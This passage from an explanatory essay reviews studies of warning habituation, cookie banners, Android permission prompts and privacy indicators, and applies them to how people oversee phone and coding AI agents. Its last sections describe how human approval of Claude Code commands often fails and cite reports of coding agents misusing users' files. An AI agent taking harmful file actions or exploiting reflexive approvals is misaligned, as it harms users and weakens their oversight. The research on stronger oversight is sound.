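Habituation is only one possible reason for the decline. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a dangerous app, so they may have noticed the permission and concluded that it was harmless, which Vance and colleagues call the "crying wolf" effect. Refusing also meant finding another app before finishing the day's work, and by the third week some students presumably wanted to finish quickly. The researchers reply that the students with polymorphic warnings had the same harmless experience and still refused more often. Since they assigned students to the two groups at random, this is good evidence that appearance mattered, but it doesn't show how much of the 32-point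 fall was due to habituation.

The size of the benefit is also uncertain. Another 32 students dropped out early, and if some left because the changing warnings irritated them, the results from those who stayed would overstate the benefit. Bonnie Anderson, one of the researchers, told BYU News that the trick was to vary warnings enough to hold people's attention without annoying them. Animation may also have made students pause, which could help even if novelty did nothing. Three weeks is also short compared with how long people keep a phone.

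The standard group's figures may be optimistic for a phone agent. More than a third of the warnings in the experiment called for a refusal, compared with about one prompt in 600 for the grocery household, and the students had a short list of things to look for. However, a household might be more careful after a mistake such as sending dinner to the wrong address, whereas the students never faced such consequences. The experiment with coding agents described later tests more directly whether people catch fewer harmful actions as a session goes on.

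Making every approval prompt polymorphic would draw as much attention to the 599 correct actions as to the wrong one. In 2017, Vance and colleagues recommended removing routine alerts and saving changes in appearance for important messages, or for new information in a familiar-looking warning. An agent could, for example, highlight the delivery address only when it differs from the usual one. In the grocery case, the agent would highlight the mother's address if most orders go to the user's own home, but not if it treats the last delivery address as the usual one.

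### When a warning looks like an ordinary notification

People may be habituated to a warning before they have seen it, because habituation to one stimulus can spread to others that resemble it. Psychologists call this generalisation. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) tested whether habituation spreads from harmless notifications to security messages.

They recruited 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into drawings and photographs. Participants had ten seconds for each picture and believed it came from a live outside website. After each answer, a small notification reported their score, and they had to click "continue" to dismiss it. Half the participants saw a security message, apparently triggered by the website, in place of the notification after their first picture, before they had seen any notifications. The other half saw it after their fifteenth picture,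 when they had dismissed 14 notifications.

The messages imitated four real Firefox messages. Two of them, requests to access the user's location and to install a browser extension, looked much like the score notification. The other two, which offered to save a program or open a spreadsheet containing macros, looked quite different. The percentages below are calculated from the odds in the researchers' model.

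| Message | Looked like the notification? | Clickthrough with no notifications before | Clickthrough after 14 notifications | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share location | Yes | 25% | 46% | 2.60 (1.20–5.62) |
| Install extension | Yes | 25% | 39% | 1.95 (0.89–4.24) |
| Save program | No | 3% | 3% | 1.00 (0.14–7.34) |
| Open macros | No | 13% | 8% | 0.59 (0.18–1.92) |

Dismissing 14 harmless notifications within a few minutes nearly doubled the share of people who gave away their location. Participants also answered the location request about 1.1 seconds faster. To check for tiredness, the researchers showed some people a picture of a yellow duck in place of a security message. They responded to it about as slowly after 14 notifications as after none, so they had not sped up at everything.

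The result for the location request is fairly solid, but the extension result only just passes a one-sided test. The evidence that dissimilar messages are unaffected is weaker. With about 60 people in each group, the interval for the program message is wide enough to include a sevenfold rise in the odds. People also answered that message about half a second faster after the notifications, a difference that the researchers treat as zero even though its p-value in their table is 0.021. The messages differed in content as well as appearance, and people may simply agree more readily to share their location once they are in a hurry.

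Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2025) later reported two field experiments and another fMRI study under the same main title. They again found that habituation spreads from notifications to warnings, and that designers can reduce the spread by making warnings look different or require a different response.

A phone agent's notices will appear among many others. An analysis of 40,191 Android users, cited by Vance and colleagues, found that they received an average of 26 notifications a day. If an agent's chip looks like the one for a download or a music player, users may ignore it from the first errand, without the weeks of exposure it took for people to tune out the permission warnings. The 2019 experiment used messages that people had to answer, so we can't infer from it how many would miss a chip that needs no answer.

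It applies more closely to the questions that agents will ask through Android Halo. A user who has ignored hundreds of harmless progress reports in the same spot may also ignore a question about the delivery address. Giving questions their own look would help, and changing what the user has to do might help too. For example, the agent could show both addresses and have the user tap the right one, so that the user could not approve a delivery with the same tap that dismisses a progress report.

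## Consent requests: licences, cookie banners and app permissions

In the notification experiment, clicking "continue" 14 times made people more willing to share their location. Most computer users have accepted software licences far more often than that, usually because a program won't install otherwise. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) tested whether people carry this habit of accepting over to other consent requests.

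Böhme and Köpsell showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool a consent dialog in one of 12 versions, which varied features such as the politeness of the request and the wording of the buttons. Polite requests lowered the rate of consent, although social psychologists had found that people are more likely to agree to them. Button labels that presented the decision as voluntary also lowered it. Böhme and Köpsell used response times and visits to the online help to distinguish people who had thought about the request from people who had answered by rule of thumb. They concluded that politeness had a small positive effect, but that it was hidden by a stronger tendency to accept the dialog blindly the more it looked like a licence agreement.

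People who use a privacy tool presumably care more than most about what they agree to, which makes the result harder to dismiss. But Böhme and Köpsell varied the dialog's appearance, not the number of licences people had seen, so the idea in their title that people have been trained to accept is an inference. People may also accept a dialog that resembles a licence because they think refusing means going without the software, as it usually does with licences.

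A phone agent could label its buttons "Deliver to Mum" and "Change address" instead of "OK" and "Cancel". The experiment suggests that fewer people would then agree automatically. It didn't measure whether people spotted mistakes, so we don't know from it whether more of them would catch a wrong address.

### A list of permissions that few people read

Early versions of Android listed an app's permissions before installing it, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. For *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 people in a laboratory. Egelman (2012), one of the researchers, reported in a talk that 17.5 percent of the survey respondents said they looked at permissions. In the laboratory, 17 percent looked at them while installing an app, and 42 percent did not know that permissions existed. Only 3 percent of the survey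 respondents answered all three comprehension questions correctly.

The laboratory percentages are imprecise because they represent only about four and ten people, but the survey found a similar pattern. Consent fatigue is a poor explanation for the 42 percent who didn't know about the request, because people can hardly tire of something they don't know exists.

Once users agreed to the list, apps used the permissions often. *Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera et al., 2015) reports a study in which 36 people used phones with a modified version of Android for a week. The phones logged 27 million app requests for things that a permission protects, or more than 100,000 per person per day. In interviews afterwards, participants said they would have blocked about a third of the requests, and at least 80 percent wanted to block one or more. Their answers depended mainly on how private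 they considered the data and whether they understood why the app needed it.

A phone could not prompt its user for every one of these requests, which came more than once a second, day and night. Android's designers therefore had to choose a few moments to ask and let each answer cover the requests that followed. Designers of phone agents face a milder version of the same problem, because a user who had to approve every tap might as well do the task without the agent.

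### Asking when the app needs the data

From version 6.0, Android asked for sensitive permissions while an app was running, usually when the app first needed them. Bonné and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys*, followed 157 people for six weeks and questioned them immediately after their decisions. Participants accepted 84 percent of requests. They refused 23 percent of microphone requests but 10 percent of calendar requests, and about half of the participants refused at least one request.

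One of the main reasons people gave for granting or refusing a permission was whether they expected the app to need it. Another common reason for refusing was that they could change their minds later. But they made 95 percent of their decisions in the permission dialogs and 5 percent in the phone's settings, so they usually kept their first answer.

People refused 16 percent of requests, about half the share that Wijesekera's participants said they would have blocked. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the earlier study included requests that apps made out of sight, when the user had no reason to expect them. Refusing in an interview also has no consequences, whereas refusing on a phone may disable the feature the user has just opened.

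Like the adherence rate for browser warnings, a refusal rate doesn't measure how many harmful requests people caught. But these refusals look more like decisions than the behaviour in the 2012 study, since people distinguished between kinds of data and could give reasons. The requests often followed something people had just done, which probably helped. Someone who taps a microphone button knows why the app needs the microphone. A phone agent, however, may ask about an address while the user is writing to a friend, several minutes after they last thought about groceries.

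### Design and defaults in cookie banners

A cookie is a small file that a website stores in the user's browser, often to track what the user does. European law requires consent for most tracking cookies, and websites usually ask for it with a banner. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz and colleagues (2019) tested different banners on 82,890 visitors to a German online shop over four months.

Utz and colleagues varied the position of a cookie banner in an experiment with 14,135 visitors and found that people were most likely to respond when it was in the lower left of the screen. In another experiment, with more than 36,000 visitors, they varied the choices and the options selected in advance. More people accepted tracking when they had only two options than when they had to allow each category or company separately. Highlighting or preselecting an answer also had a large effect. The researchers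 estimated that fewer than 0.1 percent of visitors would actively consent to third-party cookies if banners asked about each purpose and left everything off by default.

In *Designing Consent*, Lin (2026) studied cookie banners across thousands of websites. American participants installed a browser extension that showed them one of six banners at random and carried out their choices where it could. With a plain banner that displayed every option, they accepted all cookies 61 percent of the time during a week of ordinary browsing. Removing "reject all" from the first screen lowered the rejection rate by 9.4 percentage points in ordinary browsing and by 17.8 points on sites that Lin asked participants to visit. Putting "accept all" at the top raised acceptance by at most 3.8 points, and greying out options had little or no effect.

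Chrome's redesigned certificate warning used both techniques. Lin's results suggest that hiding the link to continue may have had more effect than the blue button. If the same holds for phone agents, a missing "Change address" button would be more dangerous than a brightly coloured "Allow" button.

Many of Lin's participants closed the banner without choosing, the second most common response in ordinary browsing. In a survey, 52.2 percent thought closing a banner meant rejecting cookies, although most American websites treat it as acceptance. The same misunderstanding could cost users money if an agent treated swiping its question away as permission to place the order.

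### Europe's attempt to limit repeated requests

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates that Europeans spend 334 million hours a year on cookie banners. It assumes that the average internet user meets 85 banners a month and spends 3.5 seconds on each, or about an hour a year. The 3.5-second figure could be too low, since Lin measured an average of 7.34 seconds.

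In November 2025 the European Commission proposed new cookie rules in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Users could refuse with one click, and a website could not ask again for the same purpose for six months. Users could also set their preferences once in the browser, which would pass them on to websites. Schöttle and Calabro (2025), in *Digital Omnibus reshapes EU cookie rules but leaves banner fatigue largely intact*, point out that websites record a refusal in a cookie. People who delete their cookies after each session therefore have to keep refusing under the banner system.

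Websites also have a financial reason to seek agreement. Bruegel's *EU data processing consent reform must account for market incentives* (2025) reports that fewer than 15 percent of the 10,000 most popular European websites have banners that fully comply with existing law, and predicts that companies will find new ways to steer users. A phone agent's maker has a different incentive, because it will probably lose customers if the agent keeps sending food to the wrong house, though it may also lose them if the agent asks too many questions.

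The proposal is not yet law. On 21 October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, agreed a negotiating position that removes the browser setting and shortens the wait after a refusal to four months (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). The Council kept one-click refusal and listed six purposes that need no consent, such as security and anonymous visitor counts. Member states would have 24 months to write the cookie rules into national law (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl (2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*) expects in February 2027.

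The browser setting was the part most likely to spare people repeated decisions. Lin estimates that choosing once in the browser would be worth $3.70 a week more to each American user than the best possible banner, mainly because it would save time.

### When agreeing without reading is reasonable

People who agree quickly may be using their time well, because most requests are harmless, refusing one can mean losing something they want, and reading rarely changes their answer. Google similarly tells app makers in Android Developers' *Permission Denials* that unusually high refusal rates suggest users don't think the benefits justify exposing more of their information.

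The argument is easier to check with symbols. Let *q* be the chance that a request is harmful, *L* the loss from agreeing to a harmful one, *R* the cost of refusing, *t* the cost of reading, and *r* the chance that a reader recognises a harmful request. Someone who reads and finds nothing wrong agrees. The expected cost of each policy is then:

- agree without reading: *qL*
- refuse without reading: *R*
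- read, then decide: *t* + *q*[*rR* + (1 − *r*)*L*]

Reading is better than agreeing blindly when

*q* × *r* × (*L* − *R*) > *t*

Suppose a misdelivered order costs the grocery household $40, refusing the request and correcting the address takes 60 cents' worth of time, and a reader spots the wrong address 80 percent of the time. If reading a prompt takes as long as Lin's participants spent on a plain banner, that time is worth about 7 cents at $36 an hour, the average American wage that Lin uses. When one request in 600 is harmful, reading saves an average of about 5 cents per prompt, less than the time is worth, so the household does better by approving everything unread. If the agent asks only once per order, one prompt in 100 is harmful and reading saves an average of 32 cents, well above the 7 cents of time it takes.

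Under the first arrangement, even a sensible household will send some of its groceries to the wrong address, so a low catch rate doesn't show that users are careless or worn out.

The argument's weak point is that users have to guess *q* and *L*. Someone who gives an app access to their contacts may never learn what it did with them. A wrong delivery is easier to notice, but a user who has sensibly stopped reading an agent's prompts about $40 orders may also skip the prompt about a $4,000 order.

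### Telling fatigue from calculation

Much of the evidence fits both explanations. Tired users and calculating users will both approve most requests quickly. Both may also read more carefully after a designer removes the harmless prompts, tired users because they see fewer prompts and calculating users because *q* has risen.

Some people in these studies seem to have weighed their choices. Bonné's participants refused access to the microphone more than twice as often as to the calendar, and considered whether the app needed what it asked for. The effect of hiding "reject all" is also consistent with people weighing their choices. The extra click increased the time a banner took by more than half. The added time was worth about 4 cents at Lin's wage, and people who stopped rejecting cookies may have valued their refusal at less than that, though some may not have found the option.

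Other results fit less well with the idea that people weigh the consequences of agreeing or refusing. If they do, those who worry more about privacy should refuse more often. *Mobile App Runtime Permissions and the Privacy Paradox* (2026) combined a survey of 525 Android users in China with two weeks of records from their phones, and found that privacy concerns did not predict their choices. However, people can say they care about privacy without giving anything up, so a survey may be a poor measure of what they would give up for it. In the licence experiment, users also answered differently when the presentation changed. This fits the idea only if they treated the dialog's appearance as information about the consequences of refusing.

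Repeated requests offer a clearer test of whether users are calculating or tired. If the share of harmful requests, the possible loss (*L*) and the drawbacks of refusing all stay the same, a calculating user should refuse as many harmful requests in the third week as in the first, while a tired user will refuse fewer. Students in the three-week permission experiment refused fewer over time, as tired users would, and seemed to recover somewhat after a day's break. But they may also have reasonably lowered their estimate of *L*, since no dangerous app ever harmed them.

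Lin tested repetition more directly by showing half the participants a banner at most once every 10 minutes and the other half at most once every 60. The difference in frequency had no significant effect on their choices, which is evidence against fatigue that builds up within a week. It is weaker evidence against fatigue over years, because participants had already seen so many banners that a few more may not have mattered. Cookie choices also depend on preference, so the test couldn't show whether people missed more harmful requests.

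A better experiment would tell participants what share of requests are harmful, hold that share constant and penalise every mistake. If participants still refused fewer harmful requests as the session went on, changing estimates of the risk would be unlikely to explain the decline. The result would affect how designers should build a phone agent's prompts. Putting the delivery address in large type helps a user who weighs the risk, because it lowers *t* and raises *r*, but it may do little for someone who no longer looks at the prompt. Removing questions about harmless actions should help both kinds of user.

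## Camera lights and phone privacy dots: who notices a small indicator

The light beside a laptop's webcam and the dot Android shows when an app uses the microphone need no response, unlike a cookie banner. Researchers therefore have to question people afterwards or record where they look to find out whether they noticed. In the few studies that have done this, most people missed a small indicator they had no reason to expect, and some who saw it did not seem to connect it with a camera or microphone.

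A phone agent's chip is a sign of the same kind, and these studies bear mostly on the unexpected agent.

### Ten seconds of blue light

Portnoff, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Somebody's Watching Me?*, brought 98 people aged 18 to 72 into a university laboratory and told them the study was about how people do tasks on a computer. Everyone used the same model of laptop, which has a blue light next to the webcam. Participants read a passage, wrote an essay, played the number game 2048 or watched a TED talk. At a random moment after the first five minutes, the webcam recorded for ten seconds and its light came on. Everyone then took a short paper test on the desk in front of the laptop, and the webcam recorded them for another ten seconds.

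In a final questionnaire, the researchers first asked whether anything unexpected had happened, without mentioning the webcam. On the next page they listed possible events, such as a light turning on above the screen, the webcam recording, the screen flickering and the computer restarting, and asked people to tick the ones that had occurred.

| Task | People | Mentioned the light unprompted | Ticked the light on the list | Looked at the webcam during the recording |
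|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 28 | 46.4% | 53.6% | 63.0% |
| Essay | 28 | 25.0% | 35.7% | 40.7% |
| Game | 20 | 25.0% | 45.0% | 55.6% |
| Video | 22 | 9.0% | 45.5% | 36.4% |
| All computer tasks | 98 | 27.6% | 44.9% | 48.9% |
| Paper test | 98 | 0% | 5.1% | 4.3% |

The last column comes from the webcam's recordings, which 94 of the participants let the researchers use. Three researchers separately judged whether each person had made eye contact with the camera, then settled their disagreements. The recordings are a useful check on people's memories, and the results nearly matched those from the list.

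The check is imperfect because the webcam recorded only while the light was on, so no footage shows how often people glance at that spot anyway. But all 46 people who looked at the camera during the computer tasks did so within four seconds, 33 of them immediately. If these had been chance glances, a few more people would probably have looked up during the remaining six seconds. Guessing can't explain much of the 44.9 percent either, since only 5 of 98 people ticked the light for the paper test, when hardly anyone looked up.

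So people seem to have responded to the light coming on, and those who missed that moment did not notice it later while it stayed on. An agent's chip may stay on screen for minutes, which gives the user many more chances to see it, but after the first few seconds it no longer changes in a way that attracts attention.

The differences between the four computer tasks were small enough to be due to chance. But in the paper test, almost none of the participants noticed the light, even though they were still sitting at the laptop. Their situation was much like that of someone eating with a phone beside their plate.

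### Seeing a light and shrugging

Portnoff and colleagues later repeated the video task. Across both experiments, 59 people watched the TED talk with only the blue light to warn them. Eight mentioned the light, and 25 ticked it when they saw it on the list. Some may have forgotten the light until they saw the list. Others may have noticed it but not thought it important enough to mention.

An online survey by the same researchers makes the second explanation plausible. Of 492 people with webcams, 19 said the light had once come on when they weren't using the camera. Eighteen attributed this to normal behaviour or human error. The other had ransomware and covered the camera with tape. A phone user who sees a chip they can't explain might likewise assume they started something and forgot.

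People may also notice the light without understanding it. Of the 44 people who ticked the box for the light, 20 did not tick the box saying the webcam had begun recording. The other 24, about a quarter of the 98 participants, ticked both.

Portnoff and colleagues treat the 20 with caution, because some people may not have realised that they could tick more than one event. The totals give some support to that doubt, since 33 people ticked the recording and nine of them must have done so without ticking the light. The researchers could have settled the question by asking people what the light meant, but they never did.

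### A red camera across the screen

In their second experiment, Portnoff and colleagues had another 81 people watch the video and then take the paper test. For 44 of them, a translucent red picture of a camera covered the screen whenever the webcam came on. It blinked three times in three seconds, then shrank into the upper right corner and blinked once a second for another seven seconds. The other 37 had only the blue light.

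| | Red camera and light | Light only |
|---|---|---|
| Video: mentioned the sign unprompted | 65.9% | 16.2% |
| Video: ticked the sign on the list | 93.2% | 40.5% |
| Video: ticked that the webcam recorded | 25.0% | 37.8% |
| Paper test: mentioned the sign unprompted | 40.9% | 2.7% |
| Paper test: ticked the sign on the list | 59.1% | 5.4% |
| Paper test: ticked that the webcam recorded | 18.2% | 5.4% |

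The red camera more than doubled the share of people who noticed something during the video. Most people working on paper also noticed it, while almost none noticed the light.

The share who reported a recording during the video did not rise at all. It was lower with the red camera, although in groups of this size the difference could be chance. One participant remembered "a few red arrows or shapes". In the arithmetic of steps, the symbol raised the chance of noticing from 41 to 93 percent, but at most 11 of the 41 people who noticed it (27 percent) also reported the recording:

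0.93 × 0.27 ≈ 0.25

The questionnaire may explain part of this. Its list now included a red camera image appearing on the screen, and people who ticked that item may have thought it also covered the recording. Still, most people can be unsure what a sign was about even when nearly all of them see it.

The red camera also differed from the light in size, colour and movement, so the experiment can't show which of these helped. Slow blinking is probably not enough. In a pilot, the researchers made the blue light blink once every two seconds, the fastest the hardware allowed, and found no significant improvement.

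Everyone did the computer task before the paper test, so people in the red-camera group had already seen the symbol once when it appeared during the paper test. This might have helped them recognise it. Portnoff and colleagues regret not varying the order, but found little sign that the order had affected the results.

### How Android's indicators work now

Since version 12, which Google released in late 2021, Android has shown users when an app is using the camera or microphone. According to Android's *Privacy indicators*, an icon first appears at the top right of the screen, then turns into a dot. The user can tap it to see which app is responsible.

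Android treats camera or microphone use as active while it is running or less than five seconds old, so even a momentary use keeps the icon on the screen for at least five seconds. For 15 seconds after a use, the dialog can still list the app as a recent user. If several apps used the camera or microphone in that time and have stopped, the dialog lists only one of them.

The location indicator is newer. Android Authority (2025) reported in December that a test version for Pixel phones had a blue location icon, which Google had tried in Android 13 but never released. Before that, Android could show that something was using the phone's location without naming the app. Android Developers' *Redefining Location Privacy* then announced the indicator for Android 17, with a "Recent app use" dialog where the user can also change an app's permissions.

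| | Camera and microphone | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Available from | Android 12 | Android 17 |
| Use counts as active until it is | 5 seconds old | 10 seconds old |
| Dialog can name a recent user for | 15 seconds | 20 seconds |

A person who spends half a minute writing a message can therefore miss a brief use of the microphone. By the time they look up, the dot has gone and the dialog no longer names the app.

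A missing dot doesn't prove that nothing is happening, either. The indicators cover only non-system apps, and the location dot appears only while an app is in what Android calls a foreground state. The dot may also give false alarms. BGR's *Why There's A Blue Dot On Your Android Phone's Screen* mentions a user who traced it to Google Play services and a permission for nearby devices, not to location. That is one person's report, but people would soon learn to ignore an indicator that often lit up for no good reason.

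With a written record, users don't have to be looking at the right moment. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about Apple's App Privacy Report, which lists what each app on an iPhone has accessed, and found that participants easily understood which apps had used their data and sensors. Users still have to think to open the list, and doing so after an agent has placed an order would usually be too late.

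### A dot in four simulated apps

The main test of Android's dots is an experiment by Guerra and colleagues with 122 Android users. Participants first read Google's description of the new features in Android 12 and tried them in a demonstration. The researchers included features other than the dots to hide the study's purpose. Participants then used their own phones to open a web page that imitated an Android phone running popular apps.

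Each person completed four tasks. In two, the app needed the camera or microphone to do what the person had asked. In the other two, the simulated app turned on the camera or microphone for no reason, and the dot was the only clue. The dot appeared in only one task of each kind.

After every task, the researchers asked whether the app had used the camera or microphone, and if so when. An answer counted as correct only if the person also picked the right moment. Two people reported hidden use when no dot had appeared, and the researchers excluded them as careless or confused.

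| Task | What the app used | Correct with the dot | Correct without the dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a photo in WhatsApp | Camera, expected | 53 of 57 (93%) | 58 of 63 (92%) |
| Make a voice call in Messenger | Microphone, expected | 47 of 63 (75%) | 35 of 57 (61%) |
| Publish a post on Twitter | Camera, hidden | 4 of 63 (6%) | 0 of 57 (0%) |
| Find and play a song in Spotify | Microphone, hidden | 2 of 57 (4%) | 0 of 63 (0%) |

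Guerra and colleagues found no statistically significant association between the dot and people's awareness of camera or microphone use, whether that use was expected or hidden. When people took a photo, they already knew the camera was on because they were using it, so the dot added almost nothing. The dot may have helped a little during the voice call, where other signs of an active microphone were less obvious, but the 13-point difference could be due to chance.

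Only six of the 120 people who had a dot to see (5 percent) reported the hidden use correctly. A sample of this size is compatible with a true rate between about 2 and 11 percent. The p-value for hidden use was 0.0586, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, but it isn't very informative because the comparison rate was zero by design. Without a dot, nobody could have known about the hidden use, and the researchers had removed anyone who claimed to.

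This rate is strikingly low for people who had learned about the dots shortly beforehand. They also had plenty of warning about what the researchers wanted to know, since they had answered the same question about cameras and microphones three times before the last task, Spotify. On that task, only two of the 57 people shown a dot answered correctly.

Inattentional blindness can't be the only explanation. After each task with a dot was over, the researchers showed participants still screenshots, including one with the dot in it, and let them change their answers. Of the 114 people who had missed the hidden use, ten now found it. Some of the others may not have looked properly, because they could keep their first answer by moving on. But some probably looked and either overlooked the dot or did not remember what it meant.

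Owning a phone with the dots made little difference. Of the 33 participants who said they regularly used Android 12 or later, four reported the hidden use. Education, a background in computer science and years of smartphone use also did not predict who would notice.

The 5 percent figure may also be too low for a real phone. The dot appeared in an imitation status bar inside a web page, where people may not have expected anything meaningful. Participants only had to publish a Twitter message that was already written, so the dot may not have been visible for long. Anyone who saw the dot but chose the wrong moment also counted as having missed it.

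### A pop-up that names the app

Guerra and colleagues then designed a more prominent indicator and compared it with the standard dot. They kept the same apps, tasks and questions. The new indicator was a pop-up that added:

- a red icon of a camera or microphone
- a line of text naming the app that was using it
- a red bar showing how long the text would remain
- two red bands at the sides of the screen, which widened and narrowed to catch the eye.

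It did not block the app, and it disappeared after five seconds. Thirty-eight people took part, 19 for each indicator in each task.

| Task | Correct with the standard dot | Correct with the pop-up |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp photo (expected) | 15 (79%) | 19 (100%) |
| Messenger call (expected) | 13 (68%) | 17 (89%) |
| Twitter post (hidden camera) | 0 (0%) | 16 (84%) |
| Spotify song (hidden microphone) | 4 (21%) | 11 (58%) |

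Across the two hidden tasks, people answered correctly 27 out of 38 times with the pop-up and 4 out of 38 times with the dot. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large, even with so few people.

The participants were unusually well prepared, though. Some had chosen to return after the first experiment, and others had volunteered at a public event. The researchers had shown all of them both indicators and explained that they meant the same thing. Participants still missed or misread the pop-up in 11 of the 38 hidden cases.

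The pop-up succeeded where the red camera had failed, because people noticed it and could also say what the app was using. The text is the most likely reason, but Guerra and colleagues explained their indicator in advance and Portnoff and colleagues did not, which could also account for the difference. Like the red camera, the pop-up changed several things at once, so nobody knows whether the text would work as well without the red bands.

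For a phone agent, the cautious choice would be to use words such as "Gemini is using your email" and not rely on a symbol alone. It is harder to decide when to show them. A pop-up at the start of a grocery order only repeats what the user has just asked for. It would be more useful when an agent starts by itself, as with the forgotten instruction to archive email at seven every morning, although a user who is still asleep then won't see it.

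Neither group of researchers measured how annoying people found the prominent signs. Someone who sends 20 voice messages a day might not want red bands pulsing at the edges of the screen each time.

### Where people look during a quiz and a game

People's answers after a task depend on memory as well as attention. Guerra, Milanese and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Attention and Privacy Indicators in Android*, tried to measure attention directly by tracking the eyes of 29 university students using a phone. The students alternated between a quiz and a game that needed constant attention away from the top of the screen. Shortly after each task began, one of three indicators appeared at the top for eight seconds. They were a copy of Android's privacy icon, a pulsing disk that changed between green and yellow, and a small coloured streak that moved along the top edge.

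| Sign | Average time looking at it, quiz | Average time looking at it, game |
|---|---|---|
| Standard icon | 966 ms | 0 ms |
| Pulsing disk | 2,114 ms | 225 ms |
| Moving streak | 11 ms | 0 ms |

During the quiz, the students looked at the pulsing disk for about twice as long as the standard icon. During the game, they hardly looked at any of the indicators. The streak failed to attract attention even in the quiz, so movement alone isn't always enough. The researchers attribute this to the streak's small size and its position at the very edge of the screen.

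The exact times are not very reliable. The software estimated gaze from the camera image and counted any look within 250 pixels of the sign as a look at the sign. The researchers also left out 40 of the 174 observations, mostly because students had finished a task too quickly. The signs appeared in the same order for everyone, with the streak in the last quiz, when students may have lost interest in the top of the screen. The contrast between the quiz and the game is more reliable, because the two alternated throughout.

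It does seem to conflict with the webcam experiment, where people playing a game noticed the light about as often as everyone else. The games may explain this, because in 2048 nothing moves until the player makes a move, leaving time to look around. Writing to a friend while an agent works probably falls between the two games. The writer can pause at any time, but their eyes are mostly on the keyboard and the text, far from the status bar.

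When students looked at the standard icon or the disk during the quiz, they took about two seconds on average to do so. This fits the webcam recordings from the computer tasks, where people looked within four seconds or not at all.

### Real phones and familiar signs

Little of the evidence comes from testing real indicators on phones. Choe, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *(In)visible Privacy Indicator*, gave 44 people a Pixel 6 and asked them to use the camera app for three minutes. Half had the normal indicator, and for the other half the researchers had installed an app that disguised it. In a questionnaire afterwards, 14 of the 22 people with the normal indicator recognised it, compared with 3 of the 22 with the disguised one.

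Sixty-four percent recognised the dot, far more than the 5 percent who noticed hidden use in the simulated apps, but the tasks were hardly comparable. Participants in this study had opened the camera themselves and spent three minutes with the dot on the screen. The researchers then asked whether they recognised it, not whether they had noticed anything unexpected. It is more revealing that most of the eight who didn't recognise the dot said they had never noticed it in everyday phone use.

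Some people misread these indicators even when they see them. In *I'm trying not to get hacked*, Johnson, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) watched seven adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities check the weather on a phone while the researchers recorded the screen and sound in the background. None of the seven reported noticing the screen-recording indicator during the task. When the researchers pointed out the indicators, participants often guessed their meaning from whatever was nearby. Their guesses included that a mark around the clock meant the time was "blocked" and that an orange microphone dot had to do with the Wi-Fi or the battery.

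Seven people can't represent phone users in general, but one participant's mother, a graduate, also said she had never known what the orange dot meant. Google plans to put its agents' status indicator in the same crowded strip of the screen.

One of the seven could say only that the screen-recording sign was there "because it's red", but she went into the phone's settings and turned the recording off. But none of the experiments tested whether people would stop the camera or microphone after noticing the sign. In a questionnaire, Portnoff's participants said they would cover the lens, look for help or, in one case, throw the computer out of the window.

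A sound could alert people who are looking elsewhere, but the one available figure is discouraging. In *Aware*, a 2016 study of how apps use phone cameras and microphones, malware secretly took a photo while participants browsed the web. The phone made its shutter sound, and 18 percent of participants noticed it.

A physical cover works whether or not anyone is paying attention. In *A Two-Week In-the-Wild Study of Screen Filters and Camera Sliders* (2026), 22 people tried such covers on their phones in public places. The nearest equivalent for a phone agent is a setting that blocks it from certain apps.

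Nobody appears to have followed people for weeks to see whether they notice the dots on their own phones. The longer studies have looked at other things. For example, the field study in *I do (not) need that Feature!* (Prange, Knierim and colleagues, 2024) examined whether 132 people knew which permissions they had granted to their apps.

This gap matters most for the prominent signs. Portnoff's participants saw the red camera twice, and Guerra's saw the pop-up in two tasks after a demonstration. A large red shape is bound to attract attention the first time it appears on someone's screen. In the three-week permission experiment, even warnings whose appearance kept changing lost some of their effect, and the red camera and the pop-up look the same every time.

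Repetition could also help people learn what a sign means, as Portnoff and colleagues hoped it would with the red camera, but the evidence from existing signs isn't encouraging. Webcam lights had been common for years when 20 of 44 people reported a light but no recording, and many of Choe's participants had apparently used phones without ever noticing the dot. People probably need someone to tell them what an agent's chip means, or text on the chip.

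## Approving a coding agent's actions: a test with 1,053 people

An approval prompt needs an answer, unlike a coloured dot, but users may answer without reading it. Coding agents provide the best evidence of how often this happens, since they may ask a programmer for approval dozens or hundreds of times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 people each received one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary prompts, and only 143 refused it.

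### What the prompt shows

Claude Code is a coding agent that edits a programmer's files and runs shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer, from starting a program to erasing a disk. In Manual mode, it asks for permission before most edits and commands.

A typical prompt in Anthropic's documentation describes the action ("Run the test suite"), shows the exact command ("npm test") and asks whether to proceed. The programmer can say no or choose one of three answers that run the command: yes, yes and don't ask again about that kind of command, or yes and let an automated reviewer make later decisions. For a shell command, "don't ask again" covers all future sessions on the same project. Commands that only read files usually run without a prompt.

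Even a prompt that shows the whole command may not reveal what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, including some about weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. People mostly report agents that go wrong, so these counts don't show how common such failures are.

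### What an approval rate can't show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts; its earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave 93 percent. The company takes such high rates as a sign that many people approve by reflex. They may, but a reviewer who never made a mistake could have an even higher rate, because nearly all the commands are harmless.

As with browser warnings, the overall rate doesn't reveal the catch rate. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is harmful. Four imaginary reviewers might answer 1,000 prompts like this:

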